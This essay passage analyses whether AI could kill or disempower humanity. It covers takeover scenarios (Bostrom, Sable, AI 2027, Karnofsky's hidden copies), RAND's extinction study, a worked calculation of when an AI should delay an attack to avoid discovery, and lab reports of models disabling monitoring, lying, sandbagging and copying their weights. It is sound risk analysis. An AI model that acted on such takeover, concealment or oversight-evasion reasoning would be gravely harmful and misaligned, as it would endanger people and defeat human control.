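An AI with no concern for people might still spare them if it expected somebody else to reward it. One suggestion is that the AI could later meet aliens who would trade for living humans. Another is that it can't be sure its victory is real. Christiano mentions that humans who kept control of their own AI could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have won, and reward those that treat people kindly.

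Let $c$ be the share of its resources that the AI gives up to spare people, $p$ the chance that it is in a simulation of this kind, and $r$ the reward, as a share of the same resources. Sparing people pays if

$$p \times r > c.$$

If $c$ is a billionth and $r$ is a thousandth, a chance of one in a million is enough. The forum post *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) defends an argument of this type and traces the idea to a message Rolf Nelson posted in 2007. *Message to Any Future AI* addresses the AI directly, in the hope that an AI will read it early in its development. It collects reasons for even a paperclip maximiser to preserve human lives.

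In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares argues against the hope that an AI would leave humanity some stars for game-theoretic reasons. He doubts that anyone would pay the AI to do so, mainly because they would have endless other things to spend their resources on and no particular reason to choose us. He finds it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, but those people would have died first.

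The inequality shows why people make this kind of argument when the sacrifice is so small, but nobody knows $p$ or $r$ even roughly. The AI would also have to consider simulators who reward something else, perhaps even killing people. These arguments make extinction less than certain, but they give very little reason to expect survival.

### Deaths during a takeover and after it

All the reasons so far to spare people apply best to an AI that has already taken control. Before then, it can gain much more by killing them. Suppose killing a large number of people would raise an AI's chance of taking control by one percentage point. To an AI that wants as many resources as possible, that is worth about a hundredth of everything it hopes to gain, which is ten million times the billionth it might gain by killing people afterwards. An AI willing to give up a millionth of its resources to spare people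 would then spare them after the takeover but not during it.

Christiano expects weaker AIs to be more likely to kill people, because they might have to carry out threats or might have no other way to stop people from resisting. His leading explanation for how humanity might die after a takeover is conflict among the AIs. A few days' delay to spare people would hardly matter to AIs as a whole, but a single AI could lose a large share of the resources if a rival got ahead in that time. Soares expects less conflict of this kind, because he thinks one AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage.

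Killing to win a conflict doesn't usually require killing everyone, however. The AI only has to defeat those who can resist, and Greenblatt adds that sparing people may help it keep human allies for a while. This is why his estimates for the takeover itself include many deaths but a small chance of extinction. They all assume that misaligned AIs have seized effectively all power:

| Cause of death | Large share of people die | Everyone dies |
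|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% likely | 15% likely |
| AI actively wants to kill people, or to change them so much that it amounts to killing | 8% likely | 4% likely |
| The takeover itself, if industry doesn't cause extinction | About 25% of people die on average | 5% likely |

Together these give a chance of extinction of about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die on average, so the expected share of deaths is

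$$0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.35 \approx 0.5.$$

He calls these "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic. In an earlier comment on Soares's essay, he gave a 50% chance that a misaligned AI in control would kill more than 99% of people, and he later lowered this to about 20%. His definition of death includes changing people against their will into something very different, so his figure for extinction covers some cases in which human bodies would still be alive.

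The figure for industrial expansion depends mostly on a guess about whether an AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, from its own preferences or from outside payment. Greenblatt thinks this is about 85% likely, and that a small motive would have about a 20% chance of failing to save them. That puts people's chance of survival at about $0.85 \times 0.8 \approx 0.7$, which he raises slightly because the AI might care a good deal more, or might not want a fast expansion at all. A commenter on his notes put the chance of even a slight motive at no more than 10–15%. With 12% in place of 85%, the same multiplication gives people about a one in ten chance of survival.

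## Could a superintelligence kill everyone?

An AI that wanted everyone dead would have to become too powerful for people to stop, and then reach them everywhere they live. Overpowering humanity is probably much easier than reaching everyone, since a conqueror can win without killing most of the people it conquers.

### Human dominance over other animals

Many animals are stronger and faster than people, yet people decide what happens to them, and the usual explanation is that people are more intelligent. By the same reasoning, machines far more intelligent than people would decide what happened to us. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, predicted in 1951 that machines able to learn from experience would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and take control. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, quotes this prediction and a similar one from Marvin Minsky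 in 1970 in his article *Some tech leaders think AI could outsmart us and wipe out humanity* (2025). Walsh himself is not worried.

Hinton argues that there are very few cases of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. Walsh offers the examples of babies, who control their parents, and American presidents, who govern many citizens cleverer than they are. Neither example is very reassuring. A baby gets its way because its parents care about it, so that example helps only if the AI cares about people. A president has police and soldiers, and no citizen is clever enough to get past them all. Walsh accepts that Hinton broadly has a point, since apes and ants now depend on our goodwill.

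A better objection is that people took over the planet by working in large groups and passing on what they learned. One clever person alone in a forest has little power, and for most of its history our species was scarce and had only simple tools. Walsh points out that no single person knows how to build a nuclear power station, though people collectively do. He counts such collective knowledge as a superintelligence that already exists, and he thinks competition between firms keeps it in check. The comparison with AI is limited, because a firm consists of people and can't outlive them all. But if he is right that groups matter more than single minds, the risk depends heavily on whether AI systems could form groups of their own.

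### Hundreds of millions of ordinary minds

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AI could defeat humanity without being superintelligent. He imagines a system that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, and no more. Training such a system would cost far more than running it, so the computers that trained it could run a huge number of copies. To use round numbers, suppose training takes $10^{30}$ calculations, and one copy needs $10^{14}$ a second, or about $3\times 10^{21}$ a year. The same amount of computing could then run

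$$\frac{10^{30}}{3\times 10^{21}} \approx 3\times 10^{8}$$

copies for a year, or about 300 million. Karnofsky's own estimate is several hundred million. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Google, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money to rent more computers, and do research on how to run more copies on each one.

The number of copies depends on how much computing each one needs. Developers now often increase that amount on purpose, because a model gives better answers when it computes for longer before replying. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) credits this technique with large gains on difficult reasoning tasks. If each copy needed a hundred times as much computing, the 300 million would shrink to three million, which would still exceed the number of people in any country's active armed forces.

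Karnofsky expects the AIs to behave well until they have somewhere safe to run, so people might not switch off the servers in time. The AIs might use persuasion, payment or blackmail to get people to rent property for them, or use a company's own servers while appearing to do its work. He compares this to a rebellion whose members avoid hopeless isolated attacks and wait until they can act together. People would probably see some warning signs, but warning signs often appear before civil wars without preventing them.

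His argument assumes that the AIs all cooperate against people. If they don't, the systems of different companies and governments might hold one another back. The attack on Hugging Face is some evidence that copies of one model will join in a project nobody authorised, but it isn't evidence about whether models from rival companies would cooperate.

### How a takeover might unfold

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a takeover in four phases. In the first, an AI needs its programmers' help to improve. In the second, it becomes better than they are at designing AI, and improves itself until it far exceeds people at strategy, hacking, persuasion and technological research. In the third, it prepares in secret, hiding its abilities and aims. In the fourth, it no longer needs secrecy and acts openly. It might then attack people directly, with weapons based on technology they don't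 have, or destroy their habitat through its construction projects.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story about an AI called Sable, which escapes from the company that made it. Sable gets money and acts through people, many of whom don't know what they are working for. It still needs human industry, so instead of killing everyone straight away, it releases a disease that causes cancer. People give AI more and more computing power to find treatments, and robots take over the work of those who have died, until Sable no longer needs the survivors.

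The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts the effects of AI, published a scenario called *AI 2027* in 2025, with two endings. In the "race" ending, an American company keeps using an AI that its own staff have reason to distrust, because slowing down might let China win. The AI becomes a trusted adviser to the government. America and China quickly build robot factories, and their AIs secretly make a deal with each other. In 2030, when the robots can run the economy, the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and uses drones to kill the rest.

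All three stories are fiction, and their vivid detail makes them sound more likely than they are, even though every added step could go differently. But a flaw in one story isn't a strong argument against the others, because an AI that found one plan blocked could try another. The stories also show how much depends on the physical world. Bostrom's AI can stop depending on people through a technological breakthrough, while in the other two stories people build the robots that replace them.

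### Is intelligence the same as power?

Walsh returned to the subject in September 2026, in CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?*, and argued that such scenarios confuse intelligence with power. In Bostrom's example, a superintelligence turns the planet into paperclip factories. Walsh argues that the factories would need planning permission, people would object, interest groups would go to court, and activists would block the bulldozers. He compares this to the growing resistance to data centres. He says there is "a lot of friction in the world", and that even very intelligent people can't simply impose their will on everyone else.

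Building a factory takes time, physical experiments can't all run at the speed of a computer, and any human helper might go to the police. These are good reasons to doubt that a takeover could happen overnight. But courts and protests work best against an AI that openly pursues its own project, and obstacles like these protect people only as long as they want to resist. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, governments want the factories and remove the obstacles themselves.

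Walsh is also annoyed by the argument that we can't know how a superintelligence would kill us, just as a dog can't imagine thermonuclear war. He calls this a catch-22, because nobody can rebut a plan that nobody can describe. He has a point, since our ignorance of the method doesn't make any particular scenario more likely. But that ignorance is a reason not to assume that a list of known weapons is complete. In 2024, for instance, a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work towards "mirror bacteria", synthetic organisms that do not yet exist, because the risks could be of "unprecedented scope and scale".

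### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to prove themselves wrong. They examined whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They didn't count the collapse of society as extinction unless every human died.

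The team worked through three threats: nuclear war, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate.

**Nuclear war.** Even if an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, the team expects some people to survive. People are too dispersed for the explosions to reach them all, there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. But ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, cites an estimate that a war between the United States and Russia would kill more than five billion people, though other modellers predict less smoke and milder effects. He also thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly.

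**Pathogens.** Vermeer illustrates the difficulty with a disease that kills 99.99% of people. In a population of eight billion, the number of survivors would be

$$8{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times (1 - 0.9999) = 800{,}000.$$

ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. To leave only 4,000 alive, a disease would have to kill all but one person in two million. The 1918 influenza killed 1–5% of the world's population. According to one estimate he cites, the diseases that European colonists brought to the Americas killed 90% of the indigenous population, which still left many survivors.

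Walsh adds that viruses that spread easily are typically less deadly, because a very deadly virus tends to kill its hosts before they can infect many others. This pattern describes natural diseases, and a designed one might be an exception. The RAND team thought that a combination of designed pathogens could probably come close to 100% lethality. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find and kill them some other way. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team's conclusion that it could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk but could not rule it out.

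Other experts also disagree. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that one pair of researchers considers extinction from an engineered disease extremely unlikely, while the philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk as high as 1 in 30 over the coming century. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks disease would most plausibly cause extinction in combination with something else.

**Changes to the climate.** The RAND team does not think that faster ordinary global warming would kill everyone, because people could move as far as the poles. But industry can make greenhouse gases that are much more powerful than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic produced each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The team calls this a true extinction threat that could disprove its hypothesis, though it finds it unclear what AI would contribute. An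 AI would have to run a very large chemical industry and hide the industry's purpose from international monitors.

### The four things an AI would need

According to the RAND team, an AI would need four things to cause extinction in any of these ways:

- the objective of causing it
- control over the physical systems that would do the killing, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough
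- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

Vermeer thinks an AI that lacked any one of these would fail, but that somebody could plausibly build one with all four, perhaps without meaning to. He also writes that none of the team's scenarios could happen by accident. This seems right about the three threats they studied, but not about every way an AI could kill people. If industrial heat made the planet uninhabitable, as in the calculation with nine doublings of energy use, nobody would need to aim for extinction. The first item on the list is therefore required only for deliberate killing.

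RAND analyzes the three threats separately but points out that an attacker could combine them, so that no single one had to kill everybody. Even a viable group of survivors would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, because they would be few and would have lost most of what protects people today.

### An AI with unlimited time

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, replied that RAND had asked the wrong question. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. In 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. An AI might likewise need to kill very few people to gain control. It could then cause extinction by any method, and would have billions of years to do it.

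The example has some weaknesses. The Dutch army was already losing to an invader on the ground, and the occupiers relied on Dutch officials to run the country. An AI would need human collaborators too, or machines that could do the same work. The general point is still a strong one, because most of the obstacles in RAND's analysis come from survivors who can hide, resist and rebuild. Suppose 800,000 people survived and an AI that controlled the planet found half of those remaining each year. After 20 years, there would be

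$$\frac{800{,}000}{2^{20}} \approx 0.8$$

people left, which is to say probably nobody. Real survivors would have children, and the last few would be harder to find than the first, so it might take much longer. But nothing would force the AI to stop.

RAND's findings are therefore good evidence that a sudden attack would leave survivors, but weak evidence that those survivors would be safe. The Observatory's reply does not show that an AI could take control. It also depends on people never regaining control, and on the AI either choosing to hunt them down or running industry that eventually kills them.

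### Why an AI might wait

An AI that still relied on people to run its power stations and make its chips would not last long without them. The RAND team concluded that if an AI used drones to spread a disease, the infrastructure it depended on would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died. An AI that planned ahead would therefore wait to kill people until machines could replace them.

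We can put this as a choice between attacking now and attacking later. Let $s_0$ be the chance that the AI's industry could keep going if people disappeared today, $s_n$ the same chance in $n$ years, and $d$ the chance each year that people discover its plans and stop it. If survival after the attack is all it cares about, waiting is better when

$$(1-d)^n \, s_n > s_0.$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack would have a 10% chance of success today and a 90% chance in five years, and that the AI's risk of discovery is 5% a year. Waiting five years raises its overall chance of success from 10% to $0.95^5 \times 0.9$, or about 70%. Attacking at once would be the better choice for the AI only if the risk of discovery were above about 36% a year. Close monitoring could therefore push an AI into attacking early, when it is most likely to fail.

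An AI that needed people to keep its machines running would have a reason not to kill them, but that reason would not extend to everybody else. It is hard to say how many people the AI would need. Making advanced chips involves suppliers in many countries, whose workers also need farmers, doctors and schools, so an AI could not safely kill most of humanity. It could still kill a great many people without losing anything it needed. A patient AI would also have reason to be helpful until it no longer needed people, so years of good behaviour would not be strong evidence that it was safe.

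General-purpose robots could maintain power stations and data centres, and they could reach the isolated communities that RAND considered the main obstacle to a deadly pandemic. But the AI would be independent only if the robots could make everything they needed, including more robots. An industry that could make 99% of its parts would still depend on people for the last 1%, unless it had stored enough spares to last until it could make them itself. Full independence would therefore require far more than a few impressive robots, and people could probably see progress towards it.

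People might not want to stop AI from becoming numerous and powerful. Karnofsky expects them to do most of the work of making it so, because doing so is profitable. A company that automates its factory to save on wages also removes one of the AI's reasons to keep people alive, even if the AI had no part in the decision. The friction that Walsh describes may be weakest here, since each new robot would be useful to its buyer.

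### What loss of control would require

Losing control of AI means that it operates outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., February 2026), a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, concluded that existing systems had rudimentary forms of some of the abilities an AI would need to cause this, but could not combine them well enough to do so.

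One group of abilities would help an AI avoid oversight. In laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated monitoring and then made false statements about what they had done. Some models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities when told that a high score would lead to restrictions. Leading models had also begun to recognise when someone was testing them, which makes it harder to find out how they would behave outside tests.

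An AI would also have to carry out long plans without help. Bengio and colleagues write that agents still failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often couldn't adapt to unexpected obstacles. They could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. Suppose an AI needed to manage a month of human work, or about 170 hours. That is 340 times as long, and

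$$\log_2 340 \approx 8.4$$

doublings away. The length of task that agents can manage doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and at that rate 8.4 doublings take almost five years. METR, which made the measurements, found a doubling about every three months since 2024, which would cut the wait to about two years. Both figures assume that the trend continues and that progress on programming tasks carries over to everything else a takeover would involve. It probably carries over better to hacking than to building factories.

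Finally, the AI would have to survive attempts to shut it down. In one laboratory study, a model copied what appeared to be its own code and weights to a new server when it had the chance. But models couldn't reliably complete other steps needed to spread, such as passing identity checks at companies that rent out computers.

The attack on Hugging Face, five months after the report, involved a more serious combination of abilities than Bengio and colleagues had described. But it does not show that an AI could keep itself running for months while people tried to stop it. In August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeated that current abilities were insufficient for a loss of control. It cited the February report for this claim, so the claim is not a separate assessment of the newer systems.

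Researchers also disagree about how good the laboratory evidence is. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rated 19 studies on whether they measured what they claimed to measure and whether their results would hold outside the laboratory. None did well on the second criterion. The two studies of whether AI systems can copy themselves without human help pointed in opposite directions. The paper judged loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence points towards it but has serious limitations, and did not estimate a probability.

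Uuk and colleagues found that the evidence leaned slightly against models being aware of their own situation, while Bengio and colleagues say leading models are starting to show this awareness reliably. One reason may be that a model can repeat facts about itself from its training data without using them to work out where it is. The review by Uuk and colleagues is a useful warning against reading too much into a striking experiment, but it covers only systems available up to mid-2025, so it can't show what the systems of late 2026 are unable to do. They add that a fully realistic test of the most dangerous abilities may never be possible, because no responsible researcher would run one.

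Bengio and colleagues note that an AI with these abilities would also have to be inclined to use them against people, or somebody would have to direct it to. Much would also depend on what people had connected it to and allowed it to do. For example, an AI that manages a cloud computing service has many more opportunities to copy itself than a customer service chatbot does.

These requirements differ from RAND's in one important respect. An AI that copied itself to hidden servers and resisted every attempt to remove it would be out of control, but it would still need electricity from power stations that people operate. People could therefore lose control of an AI well before it could operate without them.

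## Could an obedient superintelligence kill everyone?

Suppose developers solve the training problem, and a superintelligence does exactly what people tell it. It has no secret goals and shuts down when asked. The danger then comes from its orders. Someone might give it an order that seems harmless but leaves out something important, tell it to kill, or tell it to put them in charge.

### Harmless orders with something missing

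Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* discusses "perverse instantiation", in which an AI does what someone asked, but by a method they did not foresee and would never have accepted. Grace's notes on the book, *Superintelligence 12*, give the example of an AI that is told to make people smile and manipulates their facial muscles or brain chemistry instead of improving their lives.

In a passage of *Human Compatible* (2019) that Thorstad quotes, Russell imagines an AI being ordered to cure cancer as quickly as possible, because cancer kills someone every 3.5 seconds. The AI reads all the biomedical literature within hours and thinks of millions of untested compounds. Within weeks it has given every living person several tumours, because that is the fastest way to test the compounds.

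A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on what the order leaves out. Let $x$ be the number of test subjects, and suppose a cure takes $1{,}000{,}000/x$ years, so that 100,000 volunteers would produce one in ten years. If only speed counts, the best $x$ is the whole population of the world. Now suppose the order is to minimise deaths instead. One death every 3.5 seconds is about 9 million a year. If each test subject has a 10% chance of dying, the total number of deaths is

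$$9{,}000{,}000\times\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{x} + 0.1\,x,$$

which is lowest when $x$ is about 9.5 million. The AI would still give tumours to as many people as live in Hungary, and about 950,000 of them would die. Whoever gave the order would be horrified, because they had forgotten to mention consent. But humanity would survive. In this example, leaving out one value is enough for an atrocity, while a threat to everyone requires an order that gives human life no weight at all.

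Some innocent-sounding orders do that. An AI told to make sure that nobody ever dies of cancer again could succeed by killing everyone today.

### Do language models already know what people mean?

Thorstad thinks such examples made sense when people expected to write an AI's goal as a simple formula. He doubts that a superintelligence would understand instructions so crudely. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already far from the best, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, it answered that it would not, because the purpose was to save lives and end suffering.

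His argument draws on *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini. A language agent is a program built around a language model, with files that store its goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences. The program repeatedly uses the model to choose its next action based on those files. In an earlier experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for the height of the bottom of a red Lego brick, hoping it would stack the brick on a blue one. It flipped the red brick over instead. With a language agent, one could write "put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos", and the model would not treat flipping a brick as following that instruction. One could also add a rule such as "do not harm humans".

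Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from an estimate by Carlsmith, which implies that if somebody builds AGI, there is about a 10% chance that people lose control of it with catastrophic results. After taking language agents into account, they lower this to 0.05% on one set of assumptions and 1.9% on a more cautious set. They chose the size of the reductions to illustrate phrases like "very substantially", so the direction of the change is more informative than the figures.

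Bostrom had already answered the objection that a superintelligence would know what we meant. In Grace's summary, it would know, but if we programmed it to make us smile, its goal would be to make us smile, not to do what we meant by that. People similarly use contraceptives even though they understand that sexual desire evolved because it leads to children.

GPT-4o's refusal is therefore weak evidence. It shows that the model can explain why the plan is wrong, but not that it would avoid such plans while working on a hard task. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds.

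Still, Bostrom's answer is much less worrying if training has succeeded. He pictured programmers who had to write down a goal before the AI could understand it. A language model understands fairly well what "happy" means before developers start training it to follow instructions. They can then train it to do what people mean, and if that works, its understanding guides its actions. So if a superintelligence gave everyone tumours, its training would have failed.

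An obedient AI can still be dangerous when people haven't worked out what they want. Someone who orders it to cure a disease may never have thought about how much risk to impose on strangers. The AI could ask before doing anything drastic, but that protects people only if whoever answers understands the plan and cares about those it would harm.

### Better obedience and worse masters

An AI that understands what people mean also understands what a murderer is asking for. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to give helpful answers to harmless questions. When somebody asked it how to steal without getting caught, it gave a helpful answer to that as well. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's estimates cover only loss of control, not malicious use. Salib and Goldstein (2025), in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*,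 likewise argue that language models differ from the goal-driven machines of the classic arguments but bring risks of their own.

Inchul Yum argued in 2024 that progress on alignment may do more harm than good because it makes powerful systems easier for malicious people to use. Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, replies that Yum counts harms such as surveillance that would occur with or without better alignment, and leaves out the catastrophe that alignment is supposed to prevent. The right comparison is between how much alignment increases the danger from misuse and how much it reduces the danger from AI that nobody controls.

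That is a good answer to the claim that alignment research is harmful overall. But Kirk-Giannini agrees that misuse is a serious risk and that there may be hard trade-offs, so the size of the added danger still matters.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to pulling balls out of an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks we have avoided one so far through luck rather than caution.

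Bostrom's main example is an imaginary history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. Suppose Szilard had found that a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery were enough to make one. He could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have discovered it too. Governments could have banned glass, but pieces of it would have remained everywhere. Bostrom expects that many cities would have been destroyed by nihilists, extortionists and people who just wanted to see what would happen.

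The hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, police can't reliably stop people from secretly preparing a crime that almost everyone opposes, and no institution can reliably solve problems that need global cooperation. People also have such a wide range of motives that a few of them, the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

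The danger depends on how easy an attack is and how large it is. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one bulky nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years if the same effort could produce a biological agent that would kill billions from a single release.

Bostrom claims only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false. The hypothesis is also mostly about devastation short of extinction. He counts civilisation as devastated if 15% of the world's people die, or if the world economy shrinks by more than half for over a decade. An attack could kill more than five times that share of people and still leave over a billion alive.

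### Killing without accomplices

The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Grace quotes, thinks an evil genius with an army of robots is possible but a low priority. Such a person would need both technical brilliance and a wish for pointless mass murder. They would also have to recruit perfectly secretive, loyal and competent helpers, and avoid detection, betrayal and bad luck.

AI Impacts lists an argument that AI would remove the need for most of those helpers. Large projects have always required many people's labour, which has held back projects that most people would refuse to join, and especially projects that people would try to stop if they heard about them. A plan to end humanity would meet both refusal and opposition. If AI can do the work, the plan needs only a few willing people.

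AI could make a plot much more likely to stay secret by reducing the number of human helpers it needs. Suppose each helper independently has a 5% chance of going to the police. A plot with 100 helpers stays secret with probability $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. With five helpers, the probability is $0.95^5$, or about 77%. AI could also supply the technical brilliance. The plot would still face bad luck and the physical obstacles to reaching people everywhere. AI Impacts counters that this reasoning identifies an effect but not its strength.

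It also matters whom the AI obeys. A system that obeys its developer will refuse a stranger's request to kill people if the developer has told it to refuse. The killers would therefore need a system that obeys *them*. They might steal one, download one that its developer has made public, get around the safeguards, or work for the developer.

In Critch and Tsimerman's story of omnicide by individuals, the killers can also practise. Companies sell simulated worlds for business, science and entertainment. Some customers use them to commit simulated murder and treason, and online leaderboards rank the worst atrocities. As people get used to joking about destroying humanity, more of them start to mean it. Some want justice for past genocides or environmental damage, and some want AI to have a fresh start without human flaws. Others want to end human suffering, and others see killing everyone as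 the greatest possible expression of their own power. Several groups rehearse a worldwide attack with their AI systems until it no longer goes wrong, and then carry it out.

Rehearsal would help with coordination, but a simulation can only reveal problems its makers know how to simulate. The plotters could not be sure how a new disease would spread or how billions of frightened people would behave. The story doesn't describe the attack itself, which is the hardest part to get right.

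### How many people want everyone dead?

Bostrom argues that for almost any action, however immoral or self-defeating, a small fraction of people would choose it. His examples are Al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. According to research he cites, both groups tried to get nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them.

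These groups show that some organised people will kill on a huge scale, but not that they want everyone dead. Al-Qaeda wanted to change how people were governed, so it needed some people to survive. Critch and Tsimerman cite the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement as one of several groups that have openly called for extinction, but it wants people to choose extinction voluntarily. Most people whose ethical views favour extinction would never kill anyone. The number of people who would kill everyone is probably tiny, though nobody knows what it is.

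Even a tiny number of people willing to kill everyone might be enough. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in 100 million would do it, or about 80 people worldwide. If only one person in 10,000 has the skill and resources, and skill is unrelated to motive, the expected number of people with both motive and means is 0.008. If AI gave the means to one person in ten, without making anyone more violent, the expected number would be eight.

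Bostrom and van der Merwe, in *How vulnerable is the world?*, add that halving the apocalyptic residual would not halve the risk, since in many cases one person could devastate civilisation alone. Whether this holds depends on how often attacks succeed. Let $\lambda$ be the expected number of attempts and $s$ the chance that each one works. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is about

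$$1-e^{-\lambda s}.$$

| Expected attempts | Chance that each works | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 99.995% |
| 5 | 100% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 1% | 4.9% |

Removing half the attackers cuts the risk nearly in half if their weapon usually fails, but achieves almost nothing if it never fails. Attempts to kill everyone belong in the lower rows, where attacks usually fail, because even a terrible pandemic would probably leave survivors. So Bostrom and van der Merwe's point is much stronger for the collapse of civilisation than for extinction. Reducing the number of would-be killers should reduce the risk of extinction nearly in proportion.

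### Defenders with equal AI

The black-ball argument assumes that a technology helps attackers much more than defenders. In a post also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming more destructive. He has heard the claim about guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking and financial crashes, but has never seen a data series showing such a trend for any of them. This is a fair criticism of the claim about the past, but it applies less to a technology that could suddenly give one person the equivalent of a large expert staff.

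If everyone had equally good AI, defenders would still have far more of it than attackers, because governments and companies own more computers than any cult does. They could use it to detect new diseases, design vaccines and watch for suspicious purchases. But the attackers could choose the time and method and design a disease in secret, while the defenders would have to manufacture a vaccine and distribute it to billions of people. A delay of a few weeks could mean many more deaths. The defenders would have the advantage in preventing extinction, however, because they would only have to keep one viable group alive.

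Defenders might do better to stop attacks before they start. Bostrom and van der Merwe describe an extreme version, in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck with cameras and microphones. Computers interpret the recordings as they come in and alert an officer to anything suspicious. Bostrom and van der Merwe don't recommend this and warn that it could help despots put down rebellions. AI would make the system cheaper to run, since no government could employ enough people to watch everyone else.

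### Evidence on biological misuse

Biological weapons are the obvious choice for a small group, because a disease can spread without further help from the people who released it. The best experimental evidence on whether AI helps beginners is a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. They compared 153 novices doing biology laboratory work, some with help from language models and some without, and found no significant difference between the groups on the main measure.

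This is reassuring because the trial tested what people could do in a laboratory rather than what a model could write about one. But a trial of this size can easily miss a real effect if few participants succeed. Suppose 5% of novices would complete a difficult procedure on their own, and AI doubled that to 10%. With 153 people in two equal groups, about four would succeed without AI and eight with it, and chance could easily produce that gap. The models also date from mid-2025, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial of the 2026 models.

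For newer models, the main sources are system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) concludes that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic also judged that the model had not reached its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. These findings are compatible with the trial, because a beginner may fail at handling cells, while an experienced team may only lack the answer to a difficult question. But Anthropic is assessing its own product, so its judgement is weaker evidence than an independent test would be.

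Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end* reports that Anthropic said it had blocked a request for help with a research proposal to make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus progressively more harmful. Such research could also lead to better vaccines, so the request doesn't prove that anyone wanted a weapon, and developers can't easily separate the two uses.

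None of this evidence is about killing everyone. Helping someone make a known disease more harmful is much less than designing one that would leave no survivors. Gulf News points out that humans oversee and carry out the attack in the RAND study's bioweapon scenario. A group with today's systems would therefore still need people and laboratories, though a superintelligence with robots could replace both.

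### An order to seize power

Far more people want power than want everyone dead. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let one person or a very small group take over a state. In the past, anyone who seized power needed soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and those people could refuse. If AI systems can do those jobs, people can no longer stop a coup by refusing to cooperate.

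Davidson and colleagues identify three main sources of danger. A head of state or company leader could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to that leader. Someone at an AI developer could build a secret loyalty into systems that the government and the army then adopt, believing them to be neutral. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at strategy, weapons design and hacking. A system with a secret loyalty would look like a training failure to almost everyone, but it would be doing what the person who trained it intended.

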